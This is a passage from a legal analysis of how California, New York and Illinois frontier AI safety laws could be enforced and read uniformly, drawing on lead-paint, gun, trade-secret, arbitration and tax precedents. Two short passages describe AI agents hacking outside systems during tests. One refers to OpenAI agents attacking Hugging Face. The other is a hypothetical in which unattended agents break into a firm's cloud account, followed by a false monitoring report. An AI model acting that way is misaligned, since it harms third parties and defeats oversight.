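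Developers would point to the word "only" in the TFAIA's penalty section, which reserves the civil penalty to the attorney general. But in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the same court held that another statute blocks a suit under the Unfair Competition Law only if it actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct. Private plaintiffs can't seek penalties under the Unfair Competition Law anyway. The TFAIA also lacks the much clearer bar in California's 2018 consumer privacy act, under which nobody may use violations of that act as the basis for a private suit under any other law.

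The nonprofits may have more trouble showing that they can sue at all. In 2004 California's voters limited private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to plaintiffs who had lost money or property because of the practice they challenged. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can meet that test by spending its resources to counter the practice. The association's staff had spent at least 200 hours helping doctors deal with an insurer's policy on referrals. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. A group that already campaigned about AI would need to show that the companies' conduct made it spend more than it otherwise would have, for a purpose apart from the lawsuit.

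If the nonprofits meet that requirement, or if a plaintiff with a more ordinary loss sues, a private party could ask a judge to decide what a framework requires before the attorney general has taken a position. District attorneys and the city attorneys of California's largest cities can also bring these cases. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court let the Orange County district attorney seek penalties for violations throughout the state. So even within California, the attorney general does not fully control how the TFAIA first comes before a court.

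### Private suits in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also have general laws against business misconduct, but these are less useful for enforcing a frontier AI law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law | Unfair Competition Law | General Business Law, section 349 | Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act |
| What private plaintiffs can challenge | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices | Deceptive practices that affect consumers | Unfair or deceptive practices |
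| What they must have suffered | Loss of money or property | Injury from the deception | Actual damage |
| What they can win | An injunction and the return of money the company took | Damages and an injunction | Damages and an injunction |
| Penalty the state can seek | Up to $2,500 per violation | Up to $5,000 per violation | Up to $50,000, or that amount per violation if the company meant to defraud |

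In New York, a company's violation of another statute is not enough for a consumer to sue under section 349, which gives consumers a remedy for deception. The Court of Appeals decided this in *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), which concerned a furniture protection plan that ended if the shop closed. The buyers argued that a state law on maintenance agreements forbade this term. The court held that they could not use section 349 to enforce that law privately, because breaking it was not in itself deceptive. A New Yorker could therefore sue over a false safety claim that caused an injury, but probably not over a missing transparency report. The RAISE Act's ban on private suits also weighs against a suit over a missing report.

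Illinois is in between. Private plaintiffs there can challenge an unfair practice even if nobody lied, but they need actual damage. Violating another statute automatically violates the consumer fraud act only if the act names that statute. Otherwise the plaintiff must prove that the conduct was itself unfair or deceptive. A nonprofit that spent staff time studying AI risks would have a much weaker claim than in California.

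The attorneys general themselves have broader powers. Since early 2026, New York's has been able to sue over unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones. An older law, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, also lets the office sue a business for repeated or persistent illegal conduct of any kind. These powers matter for smaller frontier developers, which must report incidents but don't face the AI laws' main penalties. If a company with $100 million in revenue failed to report an incident, California could treat the omission as an unlawful business practice, and New York could act if the company did it repeatedly. Illinois would have to show that the omission was unfair or deceptive. The three AI laws impose the same duty on this company, but ignoring it carries much more legal risk in California.

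### Public nuisance

The states disagree more sharply about public nuisance. The split predates frontier AI, and it came from lawsuits over lead paint and guns.

In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it could poison children. Merely making and selling the paint would not have been enough. The companies were liable even though they had sold the paint decades earlier and did not control the houses, because a company that helps create a nuisance can be liable without controlling the property. The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the danger. The appeals court limited the fund to homes built before 1951, and the companies later settled for $305 million.

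Chicago lost a very similar case, *City of Chicago v. American Cyanamid* (2005). The city sued companies that had made lead pigment but could not identify whose pigment was in which building. The Appellate Court of Illinois held that lawful sales many years earlier were too remote from children's injuries.

The Illinois Supreme Court had rejected another nuisance suit by Chicago a few months earlier, in *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004). The city accused gun makers, distributors and suburban dealers of knowingly supplying a market from which guns flowed illegally into Chicago. The court doubted that the public had a right to be free from the risk that others would misuse a lawful product. It also thought the legislature, which already regulated guns heavily, should decide whether to go further.

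New York's attorney general lost for related reasons in *People v. Sturm, Ruger* (2003). The state argued that gun manufacturers knew from police tracing requests that certain dealers supplied many crime guns, yet the manufacturers kept selling through those dealers. The Appellate Division held that too many other people's decisions came between the manufacturers and the shootings, and it worried that a ruling for the state would invite nuisance suits against makers of many other products.

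These decisions matter most when a criminal misuses a model that a company has released. California could argue that the developer, like the paint companies, promoted something it knew to be dangerous. In Illinois and New York, the developer would compare itself, with good reason, to the gun makers. In Illinois, it could add that legislators have now regulated frontier models through the AISMA, so the court should leave any further duties to them. The state would answer that the AISMA preserves duties under other laws.

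A case like the Hugging Face attack differs from the gun cases because no customer or criminal came between OpenAI and the harm. OpenAI was running the test, and its own agents did the hacking. Illinois and New York judges could accept a nuisance claim in such a case without contradicting the gun decisions. California's case isn't certain to succeed either. Lead paint was still on the walls when the court ordered its removal, but the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. So Bonta will have to show that OpenAI's continuing experiments are themselves a nuisance, and OpenAI will probably reply that it has since changed how it tests.

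The split is also somewhat narrower than it was in 2005. New York enacted a law in 2021 that treats certain conduct by gun companies as a public nuisance, and Illinois amended its consumer fraud act in 2023 to cover similar conduct. In late 2021, a New York jury found the drug maker Teva liable for a public nuisance over opioids. But the two gun laws apply only to the gun industry, and they may help an AI developer argue that legislators in both states know how to extend liability and have not done so for AI.

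### One broken promise in three states

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework that an employee will watch every test in which a model can reach the internet. In spring 2028, when the framework duties are in force in all three states, it leaves one such test unattended for 14 days. The AI agents in the test break into a small software firm's cloud account and run up a $30,000 bill. Nobody is hurt. The developer then states in its next transparency report that employees monitored all its tests.

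The developer violated the law in every state by failing to comply with its framework, and its statement about monitoring is probably another violation. But officials could have trouble discovering this. The break-in caused no injury and nothing close to a catastrophe, so the developer might reasonably decide that it is not a critical safety incident and not report it. California would then have to rely on a whistleblower, a journalist or the software firm. New York could learn of it if its office had made a rule requiring developers to report smaller incidents. In Illinois, an auditor who checked the monitoring logs would see the gap, and officials in other states could then learn of it from the published summary.

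Each attorney general also has to decide how to count the violations. The laws set a maximum penalty per violation but do not specify whether 14 unattended days are one violation or 14.

| How the court counts | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| One for each day | $14 million | $40 million | $40 million |

The $40 million consists of $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other thirteen. A New York judge might not accept that total, because the $3 million maximum could apply only after a court has already penalised the company once. These figures are all maximums and exclude any penalty for the false statement.

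California's attorney general could add a claim under the Unfair Competition Law and ask a judge to order human monitoring of future tests. A district attorney could bring that claim instead. New York's attorney general could sue over the false statement as a deceptive practice and over the testing as an unfair one. Illinois could use its consumer fraud act in much the same way. A public nuisance claim would be weak in all three states, because a single firm's cloud bill is hardly an injury to the community.

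The software firm has lost money, so in California it could sue under the Unfair Competition Law for an injunction requiring the developer to keep its promise. It probably couldn't recover its $30,000 that way, because the money went to the cloud provider, not the developer. In New York, section 349 would not help, because the developer's false statement did not cause the firm's loss. In Illinois, the firm has actual damage, but it never bought anything from the developer and would have to persuade a judge that the unattended test raised a wider consumer concern. In any of the three states, it might recover the money through negligence or computer-misuse law, but that suit would not directly enforce the framework.

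Most likely, no judge will rule on any of this. California might settle for $500,000 and a promise that two employees will watch every test. New York's office might write a rule that lets automated monitors replace people if they meet certain standards, and Illinois's attorney general might accept the auditor's view that one unattended test was not a material deviation. After reading the settlement, the rule and the audit summary, other developers' lawyers would advise their clients that the same promise to monitor tests requires two employees in California, permits qualifying automated monitors in New York, and requires reasonably consistent monitoring in Illinois.

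## Uniformity clauses and official commentary

State legislators can include a uniformity clause in a shared statute, instructing their courts to read it as other states' courts do. According to Hargest, the Uniform Law Commission decided in about 1912 to put such a clause in every act it recommended. Drafters can also publish an official comment on each section, so that judges in every state start from the same explanation. The three frontier AI laws appear to contain no uniformity clause, and they have no official comments. Legislators could still add both, and experience with the uniform acts suggests how much that would help.

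### Two versions of the clause

The older version of the uniformity clause directs courts to apply and construe an act "to effectuate its general purpose to make uniform the law" on its subject among the states that enact it. According to Bennardo, about half of the Commission's acts contain some form of it, including the trade secrets act and the Uniform Commercial Code. The Commission's current drafting rules use the milder wording "consideration must be given to the need to promote uniformity of the law".

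Suppose the Supreme Court of California had held that cutting outside testing teams from three to one is a "material modification" of a framework, and a New York judge finds that reading reasonable but thinks the opposite reading is slightly better. If the frontier AI laws had the older uniformity clause, and she took it literally, she should follow the California ruling, because uniformity is the act's stated purpose and her own reading would defeat it. If they had the newer clause, she would have to weigh the benefit of agreeing with the California court, but could decide that something else matters more. If they had neither clause, she could ignore the ruling.

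Neither version helps the first court to face a question, since it has no earlier ruling to agree with.

### How much weight courts give to other states' rulings

In 1916, the US Supreme Court warned that courts could create different law from uniform wording. At the time, some state courts were ready to treat one another's rulings as nearly binding. The Supreme Court of Utah wrote in 1923 that passing uniform laws would be "utterly futile" if every court interpreted them in its own way. Later courts used weaker and vaguer language. The table draws on decisions that Bennardo and Hargest collected.

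| Court | Weight it gave to other states' rulings on a uniform act |
|---|---|
| Utah, 1923 | A "duty" to follow the highest court of any state with the act |
| Vermont, 1924 | "More or less imperatively bound" |
| Nebraska, 1930 | An "express mandate" to follow them, but only those made before Nebraska adopted the act |
| Indiana, 1993 | "Relevant authority" |
| North Dakota, 1993 | "Highly persuasive" |
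| South Dakota, 2012 | "Persuasive", although the statute mandates uniformity |
| Minnesota, 2014 | "Great weight" |

The modern phrases give a judge no guidance when she disagrees with another state's ruling, which is the only time that ruling's weight matters. Many judges never mention the clause, as in the Illinois and California cases on inevitable disclosure.

The Commission tried to make other states' decisions easier to find. Hargest describes a standing committee that reported each year on decisions about uniform acts, including cases where the court failed to cite an act that applied. The Commission also sponsored a book of the decisions in 1920, and in 1923 Pennsylvania's commissioners wrote to the state's judges to tell them where to find the decisions. Courts now have little excuse for not knowing about other states' decisions. The UNC Law Library's *Researching Uniform Laws*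 (2024) points lawyers to *Uniform Laws Annotated*, a set on the legal database Westlaw that includes each act with its comments, the states' variations and summaries of court decisions.

### Wisconsin's trade secret cases

In *World Wide Prosthetic Supply, Inc. v. Mikulsky* (2002), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the uniformity clause in its state's trade secrets act. World Wide designed parts for artificial limbs and hired another firm, Voyager, to make them. Customers complained that some parts were cracked, so World Wide ended the arrangement, but Voyager went on making and selling parts of the same design. World Wide sought its lost profits, saying buyers had lost confidence in its products because of Voyager's defective ones.

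The act lets the owner of a secret recover the owner's "actual loss". Voyager argued that this didn't include sales lost because the other company's product was bad. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley found one closely relevant decision, from a federal appeals court applying New Hampshire's version of the act. That court had imagined a thief who puts a bug in a stolen program, so that buyers blame the program's owner. Bradley called the decision "highly persuasive" because both states' acts require courts to keep the law uniform, and she ruled that World Wide could present its evidence of lost sales.

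Four years later the same court was much less interested in other states. Larry Sokolowski was a territory manager at Burbank Grease, which collected used cooking grease from restaurants. In April 2001 he left for another company, taking a list of about 2,400 customers and the prices Burbank had applied to each. He and his new employer set up a competing grease business, which soon had about 240 customers, most of them formerly Burbank's.

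The lower courts found that the information did not qualify as a trade secret, and Burbank did not appeal that finding. It still wanted to sue Sokolowski for disloyalty and his new employer for helping him. Whether it could do so depended on a section of the act that replaces other civil claims for misappropriation of a trade secret but preserves "any civil remedy not based upon misappropriation of a trade secret". Courts have read this section in two ways.

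- On the narrow reading, the act replaces only claims about information that meets its definition of a trade secret. Burbank's list did not, so its other claims could go ahead.
- On the broad reading, the act replaces every tort claim for taking confidential business information. Otherwise a company whose information failed the test could bring much the same complaint under another name.

Wisconsin's intermediate appeals court surveyed decisions from other states, concluded that most courts took the broad reading, and ruled against Burbank. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Burbank Grease Services, LLC v. Larry Sokolowski* (2006). Justice Patience Drake Roggensack, writing for the majority, relied on a dictionary's very broad definition of "any" and concluded that the section had only one reasonable meaning. She wrote that decisions from elsewhere "cannot substitute for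 our construction" of a Wisconsin statute, and added that most of the decisions the parties had cited didn't support the broad reading anyway. In her view, the uniformity clause made no difference because it concerned the misappropriation of trade secrets, and the case no longer involved a trade secret.

Bradley dissented, joined by Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson. She wrote that of course other states had the same language, since "that is the nature of uniform laws", and that the court should have asked how courts there interpreted it and why. She also asked how the text could have only one reasonable meaning when the appeals court and a legal scholar had carefully argued for another. She conceded that courts elsewhere did not entirely agree, but thought the majority should at least have joined the debate.

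Two of the majority's arguments depended on words that Wisconsin had changed. The Commission's text preserves "other civil remedies", so a court applying it would have no reason to look up "any". The Wisconsin Legislature also rewrote the uniformity clause to cover the law "relating to misappropriation of trade secrets", while the New Hampshire General Court's *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1989) kept the Commission's broader reference to the act's "subject". The majority might have reached the same result from the Commission's words, but it would have needed different arguments.

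New Hampshire's highest court adopted the broad reading in *Mortgage Specialists v. Davey* (2006). The Hawaii Supreme Court did the same in *BlueEarth Biofuels, LLC v. Hawaiian Electric Co.* (2010), answering a question from a federal court. Bennardo lists both courts among the Wisconsin decision's critics, but Wisconsin has kept its rule. An employer there can sue a departing manager for disloyalty over a customer list that isn't a trade secret. In New Hampshire or Hawaii, the same suit would probably fail if it rested only on the taking of the list.

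### Maryland's arbitration case

In Maryland, a dispute over $1,200 in legal fees had the opposite outcome. Three rabbis, acting as arbitrators, awarded Rabbi Marcel Blitz $5,000 in a dispute with the congregation he had served. The congregation didn't pay, so Blitz went to court to enforce the award and asked for his lawyer's fees. Maryland's version of the Uniform Arbitration Act allowed a court to award "costs" and "disbursements" in such a case but didn't mention lawyers' fees.

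The intermediate appeals court refused to allow attorneys' fees. Another section of the act mentioned them, so their absence from this one looked deliberate, and American courts normally make each side pay its own lawyer. The judges knew that other states had decided differently, but they declined to "move like lemmings" toward what they considered a mistake.

The Supreme Court of Maryland reversed them in *Blitz v. Beth Isaac Adas Israel Congregation* (1998). It thought "disbursements" was ambiguous in this setting, and noted that most courts to consider the question, including those in Alaska, Arizona, Nevada and Tennessee, had read it to cover fees for enforcing an award. The court reasoned that following them would carry out the legislature's instruction to keep the law uniform. But it also quoted a Tennessee decision that courts should not "blindly follow" other states, and gave its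 own reason for the result. Arbitration is supposed to be quick, and a loser who must pay the winner's lawyer has less reason to stall. The court, then called the Maryland Court of Appeals, restated the rule in 2018.

Both disputes depended on whether the text was ambiguous. Wisconsin's majority found the meaning of its own statute plain and therefore had no need for other states' decisions. Maryland's judges cited those decisions to explain why the word was unclear. Judges who consult other states' decisions only after finding an ambiguity can avoid the uniformity clause whenever they feel sure of their own reading, which is also when they are most likely to depart from the other states.

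Maryland's court also had an easier choice, because the other states mostly agreed with one another and their rule suited the purpose of arbitration. *Blitz* does not show that the court would have followed them if it had disliked the result.

### What citation counts show

Researchers have tried to measure the clause's effect by counting how often courts cite decisions from elsewhere. David Almeling and colleagues examined trade secret opinions in two studies that Bennardo summarises. In federal trial courts, 27 percent of sampled opinions from 1950 to 2007 and 26 percent of those from 2008 cited authority from outside the jurisdiction whose law the court was applying. The share was much lower in state appellate courts, where 7 percent of 358 opinions from 1995 to 2009 cited out-of-state authority (16 percent in the states' highest courts and 6 percent in intermediate ones).

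The low state figure surprised the researchers, because many states had few trade secret decisions of their own to cite. But they had no figures for other kinds of cases, so it's unclear whether 7 percent is low for state courts in general. Bennardo made that comparison for Indiana, whose trade secrets act contains the older clause.

| | Indiana trade secret opinions, 1982–2015 | Indiana appellate opinions of all kinds, 2012–2013 |
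|---|---|---|
| Number of opinions | 46 | 1,324 |
| Share citing only Indiana state cases | 43% | 52% |
| Citations to other states' cases, per opinion | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Citations to federal cases, per opinion | 1.91 | 1.35 |

(Bennardo gives the first figure in the third row as 0.73, but his own counts, 36 citations in 46 opinions, make it 0.78.)

He concludes that Indiana courts look to other states more often in trade secret cases, and finds this unsurprising given the clause. But the reason may instead be that Indiana judges had fewer local trade secret cases to cite. That could also explain why citations to federal cases were about 40 percent higher in trade secret opinions, even though the clause is about uniformity among states. This comparison is imperfect, because some of the federal cases probably interpreted other states' versions of the act. With only 46 opinions, a few with many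 citations could also account for much of the gap.

Citations don't show whether a court followed what it cited. Wisconsin's 2006 decision lists about twenty out-of-state cases in its footnotes, so it would score very high in a study of this kind. A court that adopted another state's reading years ago and now cites only its own precedent would score zero, even though it keeps the law uniform. A better test would take disputed provisions, find the first ruling on each by any state's highest court, and count how many later high courts agreed. Comparing acts with and without a uniformity clause would then give some idea of the clause's effect.

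### A proposed test, and the separation of powers

Bennardo thinks courts need a fixed rule for the older clause and proposes one with two steps. A judge first asks whether the statute is clear, using the official comments as well as the text. If it is, she applies it, whatever other states have done. If it is ambiguous, she must adopt the reading of another enacting state's highest court, as long as that reading is permissible, even if she would have preferred another. Rulings from lower courts don't count, because a higher court in their own state might overturn them after other states had followed them.

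Under the test, the New York judge who slightly prefers her own reading of "material modification" would have to follow California's, because she thinks the phrase is ambiguous and California's reading is reasonable. She could reject an unreasonable reading, such as a California holding that correcting a spelling mistake is material.

Bennardo would not make other states' rulings fully binding, partly because of the separation of powers. Legislatures make law and courts interpret it, and some judges resent being told how to interpret it. Justice Stephen Markman of Michigan wrote in 2007 that a legislature that wants a law read a certain way should write it that way. Linda Jellum, a law professor whose framework Bennardo uses, argues that legislators may define their terms but may not dictate which sources judges must consult. If a statute took its meaning from a newspaper, the newspaper's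 editors could change the law without a vote or a governor's signature. A clause that required New York's courts to follow every California ruling would give California's judges similar power over New York's statute.

Another, more practical objection is that if the first ruling always bound courts in the other states, one bad decision would spread across the country, and no court outside the state that made it could overrule it. Legislatures might then stop enacting uniform laws.

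The test leaves judges enough independence to answer these objections, but it wouldn't have changed much in Wisconsin, where the majority said the text was clear. That would have ended the inquiry at the first step. Bennardo also doesn't explain what a judge should do when two high courts have adopted different permissible readings, as Wisconsin's and New Hampshire's now have.

The precedent behind his test has also lost some of its authority. He adapted the test from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which required federal judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, holding that judges must decide for themselves what such statutes mean. That decision concerned federal agencies and doesn't bind state courts interpreting state law, but a state judge who found it convincing would probably hesitate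 to defer to another state's court.

### Rulings that come with a copied statute

Even without a uniformity clause, courts presume that legislators who copy another state's statute accept how that state's courts had already interpreted it. The reasoning is that legislators choose a borrowed law partly because they can see how it works. The presumption does not bind courts. Maryland's high court, for example, has said both that the legislature presumably adopted the earlier interpretation and that the interpretation deserves "great weight".

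The rule covers only interpretations that existed when the second state copied the law, and the US Supreme Court held in 1899 that they must be "known and settled". Bennardo would give such interpretations more force than a later ruling under the uniformity clause. He thinks they should prevail even over the text's apparent plain meaning.

New York and Illinois copied the TFAIA too early for this to help much. California's view that the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable doesn't count, because it came from officials rather than a court, and after the other two states had copied the law. Illinois also took some provisions from New York, such as the penalty for operating a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement, before New York's law had taken effect.

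The presumption could matter more for states that copy the template later. If Michigan enacted California's text in 2029, after a California appellate ruling on "material modification", its courts would probably presume that the legislature had accepted the ruling. New York's case would be less clear if it amended its incident deadlines that year and re-enacted the framework section unchanged. A lawyer could argue that New York had also adopted California's interpretation, but a judge might doubt that legislators focused on deadlines had intended that.

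### Official comments and later commentary

The reporter for a uniform act writes the official comments, and the chair of the drafting committee approves them. Judges often use these comments, and Indiana's Supreme Court has called them "a strong indicator" of what the legislature intended. Both Wisconsin decisions relied on drafters' notes, even though the second gave little weight to other states' court rulings.

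A comment can fail to settle a dispute that its author didn't foresee. According to the comment on the disputed section of the trade secrets act, the act does not affect duties that don't depend on "competitively significant secret information", such as an agent's duty of loyalty. Wisconsin's majority took this as confirmation that Burbank could sue Sokolowski for disloyalty. But the quoted phrase is looser than the act's definition of a trade secret, and a customer list with prices might well fit the phrase without meeting the definition. Burbank's complaint was largely that Sokolowski had used that information, so the comment can also support the broad reading.

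The Uniform Commercial Code also has a body, the Permanent Editorial Board, that can respond once a dispute has appeared. The Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute set up the board in 1961 and appoint its members, mostly practising lawyers, judges and law professors. Since the late 1980s the board has published commentaries on particular questions, usually after circulating a draft for criticism. One stated purpose of the commentaries is to recommend an answer where courts disagree.

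In *Octagon Gas Systems v. Rimmer* (1993), a federal appeals court suggested that a company that sells its unpaid customer bills keeps an interest in them, so the bills become part of its estate if it goes bankrupt. The court reasoned that Article 9 of the Code covers sales of such bills as well as secured loans. This alarmed the finance industry, because investors were buying large bundles of bills on the understanding that the bills would stay out of a seller's bankruptcy.

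The board answered in 1994 with Commentary No. 14, explaining that Article 9 covers these sales mainly so that buyers will give public notice of them, and that a sale still transfers ownership. Other courts largely declined to follow *Octagon*. The 1998 revision of Article 9 then added a section providing that the seller keeps no interest in what it has sold. The commentary took about a year, while the revision didn't take effect until 2001. The drafters still thought the text worth changing, presumably because a court could reject a commentary.

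One objection to relying on official comments is that legislatures don't enact them. The 1952 text of the Uniform Commercial Code expressly allowed courts to consult the comments, but the sponsors removed that provision before most states adopted the Code. Bennardo replies that a legislature that enacts a uniform act implicitly accepts its comments, much as a legislature that borrows a statute accepts the settled rulings on it. That is reasonable where legislators had the comments in front of them. The argument is even stronger in Wisconsin, where the legislature printed a prefatory note and explanations in the 1986 law that adopted the trade secrets act.

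Bennardo's reply doesn't work for the board's commentaries, which can appear decades after a state voted. No Oklahoma legislator who voted for Article 9 in the 1960s could have had Commentary No. 14 in mind. A judge who follows a commentary is trusting the board's expertise, and perhaps hoping that judges elsewhere will follow it too. Such trust came fairly easily after *Octagon*, because most people who dealt in customer bills wanted the same answer.

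### What legislators could add to the frontier AI laws

The TFAIA's instruction to construe it liberally, which New York and Illinois left out, could itself lead courts in different states to different results.

A lawyer arguing that a New York court should follow California would still have some support. The statement about the RAISE Act's signing promised "a unified benchmark", and New York judges often consult the governor's papers when they interpret a statute. Opposing counsel would respond that New York changed California's wording in several places, which suggests it did not want to match California on everything.

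Some states have general laws that could fill the gap if those states copied the template. Pennsylvania requires its courts to interpret statutes "uniform with those of other states" in a way that keeps their meaning the same across states, and Minnesota has a similar rule. That wording might cover any statute with matching text, whoever drafted it. Wyoming's rule applies to "any uniform act", which more likely means one drafted by the Commission.

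California and New York are both considering amendments, so either could add a uniformity clause soon. The newer version would avoid most of the constitutional problems. Legislators would need to limit the clause to provisions that match, and Wisconsin's reference to "substantially identical laws" is a useful model. Without such a limit, a company in New York could use the clause to argue that the duty to describe its safeguards "in detail" requires no more than California's version. California's legislators would also have to decide whether uniformity or liberal construction takes priority when they conflict.

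A clause addressed only to judges would have little effect in the early years, when few cases will reach an appellate court. It might do more if it also covered agencies. New York's legislature could require the state's AI office to explain in writing any difference from California's and Illinois's interpretations of "material modification" before it defines the phrase in a rule. This requirement would not raise a separation-of-powers problem like the one Markman described, because the legislature gives the office its rulemaking power.

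A shared comment would be harder to produce. The closest thing to one is the June 2025 report by Newsom's experts, but they finished it before legislators settled the text of SB 53. The Uniform Law Commission or the American Law Institute could write a commentary now, and judges might find it useful, but it couldn't show what legislators meant in 2025 and 2026. The best opportunity is the next round of amendments. If the sponsors in all three states published the same explanation before their legislatures voted, courts would have good reason to treat it as evidence of what each legislature intended.

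The explanation would need examples to be useful. It could specify that cutting outside testing teams from three to one is a material modification, but replacing a team with an equally qualified one is not. Developers and safety groups would fight over each example, and legislators may have left "material modification" undefined partly to avoid that fight.

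## Shared bodies of state regulators

States that want their frontier AI laws interpreted the same way could start by bringing together the agencies and attorneys general who will interpret them first. Regulators in other fields have formed shared bodies in at least four ways, and these bodies differ mostly in what they can force a state to do.

| Body | Who belongs | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
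| National Association of Insurance Commissioners | The chief insurance regulator of every state | Nothing directly, but it can withdraw a state's accreditation |
| Multistate Tax Commission | States that enacted a 1967 compact (16 in 2015) | Nothing |
| Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission | More than 40 states | Members must accept its standards unless they opt out |
| Consortium of Privacy Regulators | Ten regulators from nine states at the end of 2025 | Nothing |

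### Accreditation in insurance

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, founded in 1871, has written more than 200 model laws and regulations, but for most of its history it could only recommend that states adopt them. After several large insurers failed in the 1980s, a congressional subcommittee published a scathing report in 1990 on how states supervised the industry. The association began accrediting state insurance departments that year, partly to keep Congress from taking over insurance regulation.

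To earn accreditation, a state needs laws "substantially similar" to the association's listed model laws on insurers' financial soundness and enough qualified staff to apply them. A review team visits every five years. Failing carries a penalty because states rely on one another's examinations. If an Ohio insurer sells policies in forty states, Ohio examines its finances and the other states normally accept the result. If Ohio lost its accreditation, they could insist on their own examinations, and Ohio's insurers would complain to the state's legislators about the cost.

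Every state is now accredited. But New York went without accreditation for more than a decade and its insurers stayed in business, so the threat of losing accreditation seems weaker against a state with a large market.

Fewer states adopt a model that they can safely ignore. In December 2023 the association adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin is not an accreditation requirement, and about half the states had issued it by 2025. Illinois issued it, while California and New York relied on their own guidance. By contrast, every state adopted the association's 2019 rules on reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy) by a September 2022 deadline. Those rules were due to become an accreditation requirement, but a federal office could also have preempted the laws of states that missed the deadline, so accreditation doesn't fully explain why every state adopted them.

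Accreditation also checks only a state's statutes and its department's work, so it does not address a court's unusual reading of a required law.

Frontier AI regulators don't yet rely on one another like this, but they could start with Illinois's annual audit. If California and New York accepted the audit in place of some of their own requirements, developers would save money, and Illinois would have a reason to keep its audit rules acceptable to the other two states.

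### The Multistate Tax Commission and "business income"

The Uniform Law Commission drafted the Uniform Division of Income for Tax Purposes Act in 1957 so that states would not together tax more than 100% of a company's income. Under the act, a state averages the percentages of a company's property, payroll and sales that are in the state, then taxes that share of the company's income.

Few states enacted it at first. According to the California Supreme Court's *Gillette Co. v. Franchise Tax Bd.* (2015), states had little reason to adopt a formula that benefited multistate companies until Congress threatened to impose one. Congressional bills from 1965 onward would have limited states' power to tax interstate business. State tax officials held an emergency meeting in January 1966 and had drafted a compact a year later. Nine states joined within six months.

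The compact contained the uniform formula and let a company choose between it and the state's own. It also created the Multistate Tax Commission, which studies tax systems, recommends changes and writes model regulations that no state has to adopt. The Commission can audit a company for several states at once, but only if each state has authorised such audits and asked for one. The Commission could have set up binding arbitration between states but never did. California was so wary of arbitration that the law under which it joined in 1974 would have withdrawn the state automatically ten days after any such system took effect.

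Courts soon disagreed about which income the formula covered. States use the formula to divide "business income" among themselves, but they assign most other income to a single state. For example, a gain on land or buildings that isn't business income goes to the state where the property is. The act defines business income as income from transactions in the regular course of business. It adds that business income "includes" income from property if acquiring, managing and disposing of the property are integral parts of the company's regular operations.

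When a company closes a factory and sells it, the sale is unusual, but the company used the property every day. Courts in Kansas, Tennessee, Iowa and Alabama looked at the transaction, so they did not count a gain from an extraordinary sale as business income. The highest courts of Illinois (1998) and California (2001) treated the second half of the definition as a separate test based on the property's role in the business. Under that test, the gain from selling the factory would usually be business income.

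If a company does half its business in each of two states that disagree, the total tax on a $10 million gain depends on where the factory is.

| Factory's location | State that looks only at the transaction | State that also looks at the property's role | Total income taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first state | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| In the second state | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |

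Avoiding both results was the reason for having a uniform act, and this one even had a uniformity clause.

The Commission responded in 2003 with a model regulation stating that income passing either test counts as business income. But even in a state that adopts it, a regulation can't overrule the state's highest court on what a statute means. Legislatures had to amend the definition themselves, as those of Iowa and Alabama had already done after their states lost in court. In 2014 the Commission recommended replacing "business income" with "apportionable income", which covers all income that the US Constitution lets states divide, unless a state's law assigns it elsewhere. The effort took decades, even though the states had a permanent expert body watching the problem.

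### California leaves the shared formula

Meanwhile, states were changing the formula itself, because each could gain by doing so. Giving sales more weight lowers a state's taxes on its own manufacturers and raises them on out-of-state sellers. By 1993, twenty-five other states allowed or required at least some companies to give sales extra weight. California's legislature had kept the equal formula for uniformity, but supporters of a change argued that it now put California companies at a disadvantage. The legislature doubled the weight of sales in 1993, and voters later made sales the only factor.

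A razor maker based elsewhere might earn $10 million in all and have 5 percent of its property, 5 percent of its payroll and 20 percent of its sales in California. The state's share of that income grows with each change.

| Formula | Calculation | Income California taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | (5 + 5 + 20) ÷ 3 = 10% | $1 million |
| California from 1993 | (5 + 5 + 20 + 20) ÷ 4 = 12.5% | $1.25 million |
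| California since 2013 | 20% | $2 million |

Gillette and five other companies argued that the compact still entitled them to choose the old formula, and asked for refunds of about $34 million. A California appeals court agreed in 2012, and the legislature repealed the compact the same year. The state's Supreme Court then ruled unanimously against the companies. It held that the compact had never been a binding contract, because the member states had no obligations to one another, any of them could leave without notice, and the Commission had no power over them.

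The Commission filed a brief supporting California, in which it described the compact's tax provisions as "more in the nature of model uniform laws", which a state could change alone. Members had treated the provisions that way almost from the start. Florida removed the formula from its law within five years of joining, and the Commission declared that Florida was still a member in good standing. By 2015 only seven of the 16 members used the equal formula, and the Commission had dropped it from the model compact.

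Lee (2016), in *California tax law trumps multistate agreement, state Supreme Court rules*, reported similar disputes pending in Michigan, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas. The states eventually won all four, although Michigan first lost in its own Supreme Court and then repealed the compact retroactively.

California, New York and Illinois all now use sales alone to divide most companies' income among states. Each adopted this formula independently of the Commission because it thought the formula would help local employers. A common rule can therefore last without a joint body when it suits every state separately. Safety rules may not work that way, because a state that hosts AI laboratories could gain by interpreting its law a little more leniently than its neighbours do.

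### An insurance commission with binding standards

The insurance compact was meant to avoid the Tax Commission's weakness. In the late 1990s, insurers had to get each new life insurance policy approved state by state, and regulators feared that Congress would step in if they didn't speed this up. Under the compact, a joint commission writes standards for life insurance, annuities, disability income and long-term care policies. Squire Patton Boggs (2021), a law firm that reviewed the commission's governance, explains that insurers can choose to file a policy with the commission, whose staff approve or reject it. Insurers can then sell approved policies in the member states.

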